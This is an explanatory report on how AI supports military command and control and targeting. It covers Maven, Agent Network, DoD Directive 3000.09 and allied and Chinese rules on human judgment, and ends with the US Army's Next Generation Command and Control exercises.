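# AI in Military Command and Control: Situational Awareness and Decision Support in Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force Doctrine

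## Command and control, and what AI adds to it

Command and control (C2) is a military commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment that make it possible. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence in much of this work, including to pick out vehicles in drone video, merge reports onto a map, draft plans and match weapons to targets. Most of this software runs on computers in a headquarters, and it can influence an attack without controlling any weapon.

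The armed forces that publish on the subject divide the work in much the same way. AI gathers and sorts information and makes recommendations, while a human officer makes the decision and answers for it. The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, applied this principle in 2026 to Agent Network, a new set of targeting tools. The department wrote in a press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, that Agent Network does not choose or strike targets on its own and that "commanders remain in charge of every decision." The press release is evidence of little beyond the department's intentions.

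### The vocabulary

The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) describes command as the authority an officer "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment". Control is the direction that turns this authority into action. *Command and Control Terms of Reference*, from Air University, the Air Force's center for officer education, treats control as a form of communication that conveys decisions and intent. Software can do much of the work of control, since passing on orders and tracking who has carried them out is largely data handling, but it cannot exercise command because it holds no rank.

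The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) splits C2 into five variables: who, what, when, where and how. Communications and computer systems belong under "how". Much of the difficulty with AI comes from tools bought to improve the "how" that now also influence what a force attacks and when.

Doctrine is a service's official account of how its forces fight. A policy or a law can bind an officer, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, have since 2019 described joint doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgment as "paramount in all situations". An officer may therefore depart from a sentence in doctrine that keeps humans in charge.

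Situational awareness means knowing what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The usual model, from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels, which IEEE's reference page *Situational Awareness* calls perception, comprehension and projection. A pilot perceives the altimeter reading, comprehends that the aircraft is sinking too fast and projects that it will hit the ridge in a minute. Each level depends on the one before it, so misreading the altimeter leads to errors in the other two.

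Headquarters try to share that awareness through a common operating picture (the Pentagon's term is "common operational picture"), a single display of friendly, enemy and neutral forces that several headquarters use at once. Two officers may still draw different conclusions from the same symbols, and a wrong symbol misleads every headquarters at the same time.

### One contact, from sensor to order

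A hypothetical case shows where AI enters command and control. An Air Force drone filming a coast road at dusk records a truck under some trees, carrying a long load that could be a missile launcher or timber. Responding involves five steps: detecting, identifying, proposing options, deciding, and directing the action and checking its result.

A computer-vision model handles detection. Trained on many labeled pictures, it examines the video and draws a box labeled "launcher" around the truck. Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, shows the user a yellow box, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The case for automating this step is strong because people cannot review imagery as fast as cameras collect it. A technology chief at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst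 would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery.

A box alone is a poor reason to attack. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 trucks use the road and 10 of them are launchers. A model that flags 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other trucks will draw about 9 correct boxes and about 50 false ones. Fewer than one in six boxed trucks is a launcher, even though the model's error rates seem low.

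The headquarters therefore needs other evidence to identify the truck. Data fusion software matches reports from different sensors by place and time and joins them into a single track on the map. Suppose a Navy ship has picked up a radio signal from the same spot, and 80 percent of launchers emit that kind of signal but only 2 percent of other trucks do. Roughly seven in eight trucks with both a box and a signal are launchers. This estimate holds only if the two sources' errors are independent. If an analyst classified the signal as a launcher's because the box was already on the screen, the second report adds no evidence, even though the map will still show two sources.

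Until recently people did most of this joining by hand. Analysts read data off one system and typed it into another, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, calls the "swivel chair" approach in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said this took 97 percent of analysts' time, leaving 3 percent for analysis. By 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS, which cites journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project.

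The next step is to compare options. An optimization program searches the possible pairings of weapon and target for the one that scores best within set limits. Maven's users can compare strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, and an algorithm proposes a ranking. Suppose an Army battery can hit the truck in four minutes, and an aircraft can hit it in eleven with a smaller bomb. The battery ranks first if the score counts only speed, but the aircraft may rank first if the score also counts likely damage to the farmhouse next to the trees. The list won't include sending a patrol to look unless someone has entered that as an option.

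Two newer kinds of AI also work at this step. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, answer an officer's questions in plain English and draft a course of action, meaning one candidate plan for the mission. Software agents are programs, often with a language model inside, that carry out a series of tasks without a prompt for each one. An agent might query the fuel database, check which units are free and write up the result. The tools in Agent Network are agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems. According to the Department of War, they are supposed to give commanders options "within seconds". MeriTalk, a trade publication, dates the launch to June 25, 2026 and describes the agents as human-supervised.

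Better options do not necessarily mean faster strikes. In one Pentagon experiment, engineers connected an operations system to a logistics system so that planners could immediately see whether supplies would support a proposed plan. Before that, according to GAO, planners had collected operations and logistics information separately and combined it in documents and slides.

The commander makes the decision, weighing the rules of engagement (what force the orders permit, and when), the law, and the purpose of the operation. The commander may also know things that aren't in any database, such as that the farmer is expecting a timber delivery. Officially, no AI works at this step, but a Pentagon requirements document from October 2024 is less clear. It lists the functions that future C2 systems should perform, and one of them, in GAO's summary, is to generate courses of action "and select optimal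 courses". "Select" may only mean putting one plan at the top of a list, but a designer could also read it as permission to leave the others out.

Last, the software passes the order to the battery, the drone monitors the road, and someone has to judge whether the strike worked. Image recognition can help here too, but it can also repeat an earlier error. If the truck was carrying timber, a model that misidentified it as a launcher before the strike may well identify the wreckage as a destroyed launcher afterwards. The mistake then goes into the record as a success, and engineers may use it to train the next version.

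### Linking the services

In this example, an Air Force drone, a Navy ship and an Army battery trade data within minutes. In practice they often cannot, because each service bought systems to suit itself, with its own data formats and security levels. The American effort to fix this is called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Joint" means several services, "combined" means allies are included, and the domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The Pentagon set out the goals in 2019 and added "combined" to the name in 2023.

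CJADC2 is a concept, not a single machine or program. The early slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", where a shooter is any unit that can fire. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. The current plan is to link selected systems so that a commander can find and use the data that matter.

Each service brings its own piece:

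- The Army contributed a series of experiments, Project Convergence, and is now building Next Generation Command and Control, whose place in the joint scheme an Army officer sets out in Barrett's *From Tactical Edge to Global Reach*.
- The Navy has Project Overmatch, which develops the networks that ships need when they fight far apart.
- The Air Force is joining its sensors, weapons and logistics in the DAF Battle Network, which takes in roughly 50 programs, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader*.
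- The Space Force, which belongs to the same department, brings its programs into that network.
- The Marine Corps concentrates on moving data between small units far forward and their joint and allied partners, as Eckstein (2024) reported in *Marines’ tech chief unveils latest network, command-and-control effort*.

When GAO reviewed these pieces in 2025, it was unclear whether they added up to a whole. Its auditors interviewed officials at all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations, and at several of them nobody could explain how their own projects fit into CJADC2. The Pentagon had no framework to guide spending or measure progress. Excessive secrecy was a serious obstacle, and the officials GAO spoke to knew of no one working on it. But Central Command told the auditors that data-sharing tools from one series of experiments had increased tenfold the number of targets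 it could identify and act on in a day. That figure does not show how many of the targets were correct.

Since then the department has settled on Maven as a common front end, at least for now. Maven is emerging as the user interface for CJADC2, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). In a September talk, a Pentagon official said more than 100,000 people use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

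### Advice, approval and autonomy

Everything in the truck example is decision support, meaning software that sorts information or recommends options to a person who then decides. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets with no further human action once a person has activated it. In the United States, a separate policy, Directive 3000.09, governs these weapons.

The same AI can serve both purposes. CSIS recounts that in 2026 Anthropic, whose language model Claude was used in Maven, refused to give up contract terms that restricted the model's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon moved to drop the company. The terms mattered because nothing in the model itself determines which purpose it is used for.

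Specialists describe the person's position in relation to a loop, the cycle from sensing to acting. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. A banking app works like this when it fills in the payee and the amount, then waits for the customer to press "confirm". With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person vetoes it. Adaptive cruise control brakes and accelerates by itself while the driver watches, ready to take over. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can step in. An airbag inflates in a few hundredths of a second, before the driver can react.

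In the truck example, "in the loop" means that the battery holds fire until an officer approves the strike. "On the loop" would mean that the system displays a message that the battery will fire in thirty seconds unless someone objects, and "out of the loop" would mean that a munition patrols the road and selects which trucks to attack. These labels specify what role a person has in the decision to fire but not how much thought goes into it, so an officer who approves forty strikes in a minute is still formally in the loop.

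Decision support begins to overlap with autonomy when people have little time to review each target. A targeting team in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day during one operation, and officials there told GAO that better AI might raise the number to 5,000. Spread over 24 hours, that is one target every 17 seconds. With ten people on duty around the clock, each would have just under three minutes per target, with no breaks. The 5,000 figure is a forecast, and processing a target is not the same as striking it. A quick approval can also be sound if other people checked the target carefully the day before. But if the final approval is the only real check, only a few seconds of human attention distinguish the system from an autonomous one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that check less reliable.

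CSIS is more favorable and argues that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigor or judgment. It reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. The comparison is good evidence of efficiency, but it does not include a measure of rigor, such as the share of wrong identifications with and without the software.

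More time before the final click would solve only part of the problem. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that AI systems increasingly determine which data count as valuable and how options reach the commander, so the advantage lies in controlling "the decision environment itself". The officer looking at the truck may have ten minutes to decide and be free to choose between the battery and the aircraft, but if the list never included the patrol, the officer would have to think of it unprompted.

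## Who must decide: the written rules in the United States, allied states and China

The best-known American rule on human decisions in war covers weapons, and most of the software in the truck example falls outside it. The Department of Defense first issued the rule in 2012. The updated version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

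This requirement concerns design, and a weapon can meet it if an officer exercises judgment well before the weapon fires, by choosing where to send it, for how long and against what targets. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* states that the directive aims to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

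### Who reviews a weapon

How much review a weapon gets depends mostly on who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it.

An operator may select a group of targets, but it must be a particular group, such as one flotilla of enemy ships, rather than a general type, such as a model of tank. A missile fired at a particular truck on a coast road is therefore semi-autonomous, while a munition that patrols the road looking for launchers is autonomous.

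Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, three people must agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief on the panel. The reviewers check, among other things, that:

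- the weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks for instructions;
- testers have tried it under realistic conditions, including the countermeasures an enemy might use;
- trained operators can understand its interface and switch its functions on and off;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment sends the weapon back for new approval.

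Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by firing at equipment, such as incoming missiles, because these systems may have to react within seconds. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

### Software that recommends targets

The directive excludes cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles, and autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that ranks targets on a headquarters computer has no warhead and doesn't fire anything, so on an ordinary reading it belongs in the last group.

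This puts the boundary in an odd place. The directive lists pointing out possible targets to an operator among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons. It requires realistic testing, operator training and an understandable interface when the software that does this is part of a missile battery, but not when the same software runs on a server that feeds the battery.

The narrower reading of "weapon system", which leaves Maven out, seems more natural because Maven serves many weapons without being part of any one of them. A lawyer could still argue for a wider reading. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with all the related equipment, services and people it needs to be self-sufficient, and a battery that cannot find targets without Maven is arguably not self-sufficient.

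Other rules still apply to planning tools. The law of war and the rules of engagement bind the officer who orders a strike, whatever software recommended it, and ordinary procurement rules require some testing. In the truck example, though, the directive would cover the missile but not the mistaken box, the ranking or the list without a patrol on it, so the officer could exercise all the judgment the directive calls for, over a weapon that works perfectly, and still destroy a load of timber.

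### How much judgment is "appropriate"

Critics have long complained that the directive's central phrase is vague. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the requirement "has lacked a clear definition". The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and does not specify what a person must know before making one. An officer who studies a target for an hour and one who glances at it could both claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgment, and it would be hard to show from the directive's text that either was wrong.

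American officials defend the vagueness as flexibility. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, the US government argued that there is "not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. A ship's crew facing twenty incoming missiles has seconds to respond, while an attack on a parked truck beside a farmhouse can usually wait. A minimum review time long enough for the truck attack could leave the ship's crew no time to stop the missiles.

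That is a good argument against a single number, but a weaker one against having any criteria at all. A rule could, without fixing a time, require for example that the person approving a strike can see which sensors identified the target and whether their reports are independent. The directive's closest provision requires interfaces that operators can understand, but it applies only to weapons.

### From five principles to an "AI-first" force

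Planning tools do fall under a broader set of rules, the five ethical principles for AI that the Secretary of Defense adopted on February 21, 2020. These apply to the department's AI in general, and the 2023 directive repeats them:

- *Responsible*: personnel use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
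- *Traceable*: the relevant people understand the technology and can audit its data sources and methods.
- *Reliable*: each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses throughout its life.
- *Governable*: people can detect unintended behavior and can disengage or deactivate a system that shows it.

Reliability is probably the most useful of the five principles for the truck. If engineers had tested the launcher detector only on desert imagery, using it on a wooded coast would fall outside its tested use. The responsibility principle repeats the directive's word "appropriate" and has the same weakness. None of the five requires a panel of named officials to sign off on a planning tool before it enters service.

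The Department of War's strategy of January 9, 2026 has different priorities (Department of War, 2026). In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth directs the department to become an "AI-first" force, which means redesigning plans and procedures around AI instead of adding AI to the old ones. One of its seven flagship projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result.

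The strategy does not define "execution", and the term does not fit easily under decision support. It may mean only that agents pass on orders and track a strike after an officer has decided, or it could mean that agents carry out steps of the attack themselves. The June press release on Agent Network, with its assurance about commanders, supports the first reading.

The strategy mentions neither the five principles nor human judgment. Its passage headed "Responsible AI" instead bars models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. Hegseth also lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in statute. The memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

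Hegseth also wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. That is very little time to test a model within each of its military uses, as the 2020 principle of reliability requires. There is still a serious case for speed, because an outdated model may make more mistakes than its successor, so a long review can lead to deaths. The strategy did not repeal the principles or Directive 3000.09. But neither is a statute, and Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to bring existing AI guidance into line with the new memorandum.

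### The supplier's limits and the state's

Hegseth's memorandum also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, which fed a dispute over whether the supplier or the state may set limits on use. Anthropic refused to give up safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as Liang recounts, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), describes two conflicting court decisions. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's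 ability to influence its models was a security risk. This argument is strongest during an operation, when a company that can alter or withdraw a tool has power over the outcome that no voter or superior officer gave it. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails, and "lawful" is a loose limit when no statute defines how much a person must decide. Contracts are a poor way to settle that question for a whole army, but a company can decline to sell for a use it thinks unsafe without claiming any authority to command.

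In June, the White House made the government's side of this argument general policy. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which American personnel depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. Observers largely took the memorandum as a response to the Anthropic dispute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

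### Rewriting the directive

The same presidential memorandum, signed on June 5, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was September 3, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

The memorandum's wording suggests what direction an update might take. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. That definition fits a person on the loop at least as well as a person in the loop. The phrase "appropriate human oversight" occurs once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. Commanders remain accountable under the memorandum, but the obligations listed in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, not the use of force.

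Some who want a new directive want it to cover more. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system and changing the official definitions to match. That would close the gap for tools like Maven, but it could be unworkable if it came with the full senior review, because each substantial change to the algorithms would need new signatures. A lighter version might extend only the rules on testing, training and interfaces to software that recommends targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* also argues for limited changes to the definitions.

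Others worry that a hurried rewrite will weaken the existing rules. A week after the memorandum, the Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that any cut in safeguards or disruption of rigorous reviews risked friendly fire and harm to civilians. He added that American forces depend on bases and flight rights in allied countries, and that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into causing an incident so that the host withdraws that access. His first question in the letter was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". Gallego thus treats a bad recommendation as the same kind of danger as a malfunctioning weapon, which the 2023 directive does not do.

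### Congress and the 2027 defense act

A directive is department policy, so the Secretary can change it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put the central requirement into law through its draft of the annual defense act for fiscal 2027. The draft kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision meant to keep lethal force under human authority.

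The draft also attached specific requirements to the old phrase. According to Liang, systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give their controllers enough monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. If the final law covered planning tools, the record-keeping rule would be especially valuable for them. After a wrong strike, investigators could use the records to find out whether the second report on the truck was independent evidence or just repeated the first.

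Other provisions would write the existing weapon reviews into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. The committee assigned much of the performance checking to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose funding the administration's budget request would cut by two-thirds. The draft prohibited the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but, unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, did not ban AI from nuclear targeting. But the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of AI and largely endorsed autonomous weapons.

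The House took a lighter approach, instructing the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind and leaving the details to the department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, and a motion to bring the Senate's bill to the floor had failed on July 14. Outside groups continued to press for the stricter rules, including the Center for American Progress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

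On December 8 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise bill, which negotiators had drawn from the committee's draft and the House bill. Their announcement does not indicate what became of the human-judgment provisions. The research part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels and a pilot program on data security for AI systems, neither of which defines a commander's role. Until Congress enacts language like the Senate's, the American requirement for human judgment rests on a policy that the President has already ordered the Pentagon to rewrite.

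### British, NATO and Australian wording

America's allies use similar phrases, but small differences in wording change what a commander has to do. The British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, safe, responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. "Involvement" is weaker than "judgment", because a person who enters a search area into a weapon is involved in any attack that follows, even if they gave the target little thought. The ministry accepts that involvement may be live supervision or limits that people set in advance.

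Under a separate British principle, human responsibility for AI-enabled systems "must be clearly established", with defined means of human control throughout a system's life. The principle covers planning tools as well as weapons. A British commander who used software to choose between the battery and the aircraft would need to know who answers for the result and how people control the software. The principle does not specify how closely the commander must examine the software's recommendation.

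NATO's members agreed on their own AI principles in 2021. They committed to developing and using AI applications with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase that comes from the American principles of the previous year, and stated that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Directive 3000.09 calls for human judgment, whereas this text applies the word "human" to responsibility. Read literally, it requires that a person be answerable and that somebody take care, but it doesn't reserve any particular decision for the commander. Diplomats wrote the principles for an alliance that then had thirty members, and each member applies them through its own laws and orders.

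*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), Australia's best-known text, is a technical report from the defense department's research arm, not official policy. It takes the form of questions, such as "Who is responsible for AI?" and "How is AI controlled?", along with others about trust, law and record-keeping. Australia's 2019 paper for the Geneva talks describes a "system of control", in which limits build up from design and legal review through training to the orders for a mission and the review afterwards. The commander is one part of this system. The approach is realistic about how many people shape a strike before anyone approves it, but each of them may assume that someone else made the important check.

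The British and NATO principles cover planning software, which the American directive leaves out, but they lack the directive's named reviewers and specific tests. None of these texts specifies how much of the evidence behind a recommendation a commander must examine before accepting it.

### China and the "intelligentized" commander

Chinese diplomats use stronger language about control. In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, China called on states to keep relevant weapon systems under human control at all times and to ensure that people can halt them. The ban China proposed the next year was much narrower. It would cover "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which are lethal, run without human control for their entire mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and can evolve beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the ban would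 not cover any weapon that people can switch off.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects war to become "intelligentized", with AI used throughout sensing, command and attack, but it also has doubts about its own officers. Chinese military media have for years repeated a criticism known as the "five incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. For the PLA, software that assesses the battlefield and proposes a plan is therefore partly a remedy for weak command. American and allied rules are written for capable officers who need room to use their judgment. Officers who lack confidence or experience have more to gain from good advice, but they are also less likely to notice when advice is bad.

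Politics limits how far the PLA can delegate. It is the armed force of the Communist Party, its commanders share authority with political commissars, and Party committees make the major decisions. A commander's personal discretion therefore matters less in China's system than in the American one, and letting a machine act on its own would weaken the Party's authority as well as the commander's. In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defense University had built an "AI commander" to play the senior commander in large computer war games. They let the program make decisions on its own because it was confined to the laboratory, where no real forces would carry them out.

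Chinese specialists have technical doubts too. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of the writers worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and AI too unreliable to trust in combat. Journal articles are better evidence of what experts debate than of what Chinese headquarters do, and the PLA publishes no equivalent of Directive 3000.09 that outsiders could compare with its practice.

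In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping publicly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not address the AI that might detect an apparent attack, estimate its size and draw up the list of responses for a president to choose from.

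## The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control

US Army doctrine leaves many decisions to the officer nearest the fight. Under this approach, called mission command, a commander states what a force must achieve and why, and subordinates work out how. Since 2025, two Army divisions have tested Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network of radios, computers and software that should give subordinates better information. It also shows superiors much more of what their subordinates are doing.

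### Why armies delegate

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the main doctrinal text, bases its case for mission command mostly on information. No one person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, or could keep up with them all. People on the spot often understand events better than headquarters does, and they can act before an opportunity disappears. The manual traces mission command to Prussian officers who reformed their army after Napoleon defeated it. It also rejects the idea that machines or calculations can precisely control a war.

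The problem is especially hard in land war. A division of 10,000 or more soldiers fights as hundreds of small groups spread over broken ground, where hills, woods and buildings hide units from each other and block radio signals. Its general cannot see most of the division, whereas a ship's captain can direct a whole crew from one room.

A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result. Suppose an Army captain has orders to seize a bridge by dawn but finds it already destroyed. If the captain knows that the intent is to get a brigade across the river, the company can look for a ford without waiting for new orders. The Army wants soldiers two levels down to remember the intent easily, so it should probably be no longer than a brief paragraph. One model in an Army manual is an 1864 letter in which Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up an opposing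 army and left him "free to execute it in your own way".

Delegation has limits. The manual recommends tighter control when many units must act at the same moment, as in a river crossing or a helicopter assault, and looser control in a pursuit. Commanders can delegate authority, but they stay responsible for what their subordinates do. To use that authority well, subordinates need competence, their commander's trust and a good understanding of the wider situation, and NGC2 can help most directly with the last of these.

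### Four layers, and where the AI sits

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit published in August, describes NGC2 as a stack of four layers:

- *Transport* moves data between users, over high-frequency radios, jam-resistant satellite links and other connections.
- *Infrastructure* stores and processes the data, both in the cloud and on computers that keep working without it.
- *Data* gives every application a common source of information, so that artillery and supply staffs no longer keep separate records.
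- *Applications* are the tools soldiers use, including the common operating picture and the artillery software.

Most of the AI is in the data and application layers. In the data layer, AI services help process and share reports from different sources. In the applications, AI picks out targets in video, predicts what supplies units will need and helps with planning, according to *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026). COA-GPT, which drafts whole plans, is a separate research system. Lower down, the handheld devices of forward observers, the soldiers who spot targets for the artillery, also use a little AI to help run the radio network.

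The Army leaves the decision to fire to a person. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) explains that models trained by the 4th Infantry Division review sensor data and nominate targets, and the commander then decides whether to order a fire mission.

The Army requested $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal 2026, with nearly 90 percent for transport and infrastructure and about 4 percent for the data layer. Radios cost more than software, so these shares don't measure importance, but they do reflect a constraint on AI, which needs data and computing power that front-line units may be short of. Col. Chris Anderson, who manages the Army's data and AI work for command and control, said that AI at the strategic level has almost unlimited computing, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story."

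The 4th Infantry Division's partial solution is to carry the computers with it. Its commander's Stryker, an eight-wheeled armored vehicle, is a hub that runs applications locally, and other vehicles connect to it when the link to the cloud is poor. This also lets the division split its headquarters into small, mobile groups, which are harder to find than a field of tents and antennas. *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes* (Stenson, 2026) discusses a doctrine note, published in May, on these groups.

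### One artillery mission

The new software changes how the Army handles artillery missions. Under the older process, a target goes through four staff groups before a howitzer fires, according to Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025). A strike cell of intelligence and artillery staff vets the target, largely by hand. A second cell manages the airspace and chooses a weapon. If it chooses artillery, a third group picks the unit with the best position and the most ammunition. The fourth group, the fire direction cell, then sends the mission to the gun. The software that supports this work, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, entered service in 1995.

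Its replacement, the Artillery Execution Suite, is one of NGC2's applications. In February 2026 artillery soldiers of the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii used it for a mission that was digital from start to finish, which Bailey (2026), in *Two divisions team up to transform the Army*, describes. It went as follows:

1. A forward observer reported a target, and the report entered the data layer.
2. Headquarters at several levels received it at the same time and could decide which weapon to use.
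3. The Artillery Execution Suite drew the target's details from the data layer, and the fire direction center used it to calculate how to aim.
4. The center sent the result to the gun, and the crew fired.

In this mission, AI sorted the targeting data arriving from different sensors. The later step of calculating how to aim the howitzer is ordinary ballistics and needs no AI.

Most of the published times measure how long a crew takes to get ready. During rehearsals in September 2025, soldiers spent more than two hours fixing a fault in how the old system counts days. Another crew, using the new software, was online before it had finished digging the holes that steady the howitzer. The Gazette's *Fort Carson starts testing new Army-wide communications system* reports that the old system can take 45 minutes to restart. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command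 and control with NGC2* gives a figure of under 30 seconds for the new one, which appears to come from Anduril, the main contractor. In these comparisons, the old system was performing badly and the new one was performing well. Still, soldiers have described such faults as common, and Army officials have concluded from the war in Ukraine that a unit has seven or eight minutes to move before the enemy fires on it.

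*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites a simulation by engineering students at West Point, the Army's academy, in which AI decision aids cut the full sensor-to-shot time from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. The reduction is useful, but the simulation was a classroom exercise and did not test NGC2.

A sergeant major in the 25th Division's artillery said that passing data from machine to machine takes out "the element of human error". It takes out typing errors, but not an observer's errors in identifying a target. If the observer mistakes a timber truck for a launcher, the truck's coordinates now reach the gun accurately and sooner, which makes the initial vetting more important.

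### From one gun to a division

The 4th Infantry Division tested the full stack in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting, mostly at Fort Carson, Colorado. The first ran from September 14 to 18, 2025, and centered on one observer and one howitzer. According to the U.S. Army's *'It's about lethal formations'*, the artillery software arrived on a Sunday night, and soldiers trained on it on Monday and fired live that night. Officials described the exercise as a validation of the system rather than a stress test.

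Ivy Sting 2 followed in the autumn with three guns, a drone and AI target recognition. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said in a press briefing published as the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025) that his soldiers had spent a week training the AI to identify the division's old target-practice vehicles as tanks. The AI then identified one as a tank, which generated a fire mission. This showed that the software could pass an identification to the guns. It was weak evidence that the AI can recognize tanks, because the test used the same kind of vehicles, on the same range, as the training.

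In December, during Ivy Sting 3, the division's command groups spread out and communicated on the move. By Ivy Sting 4, early in 2026, the network linked six guns. A tank and several other vehicles carried sensors that reported their fuel and ammunition, and soldiers wore sensors that tracked their vital signs, as Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026) reports.

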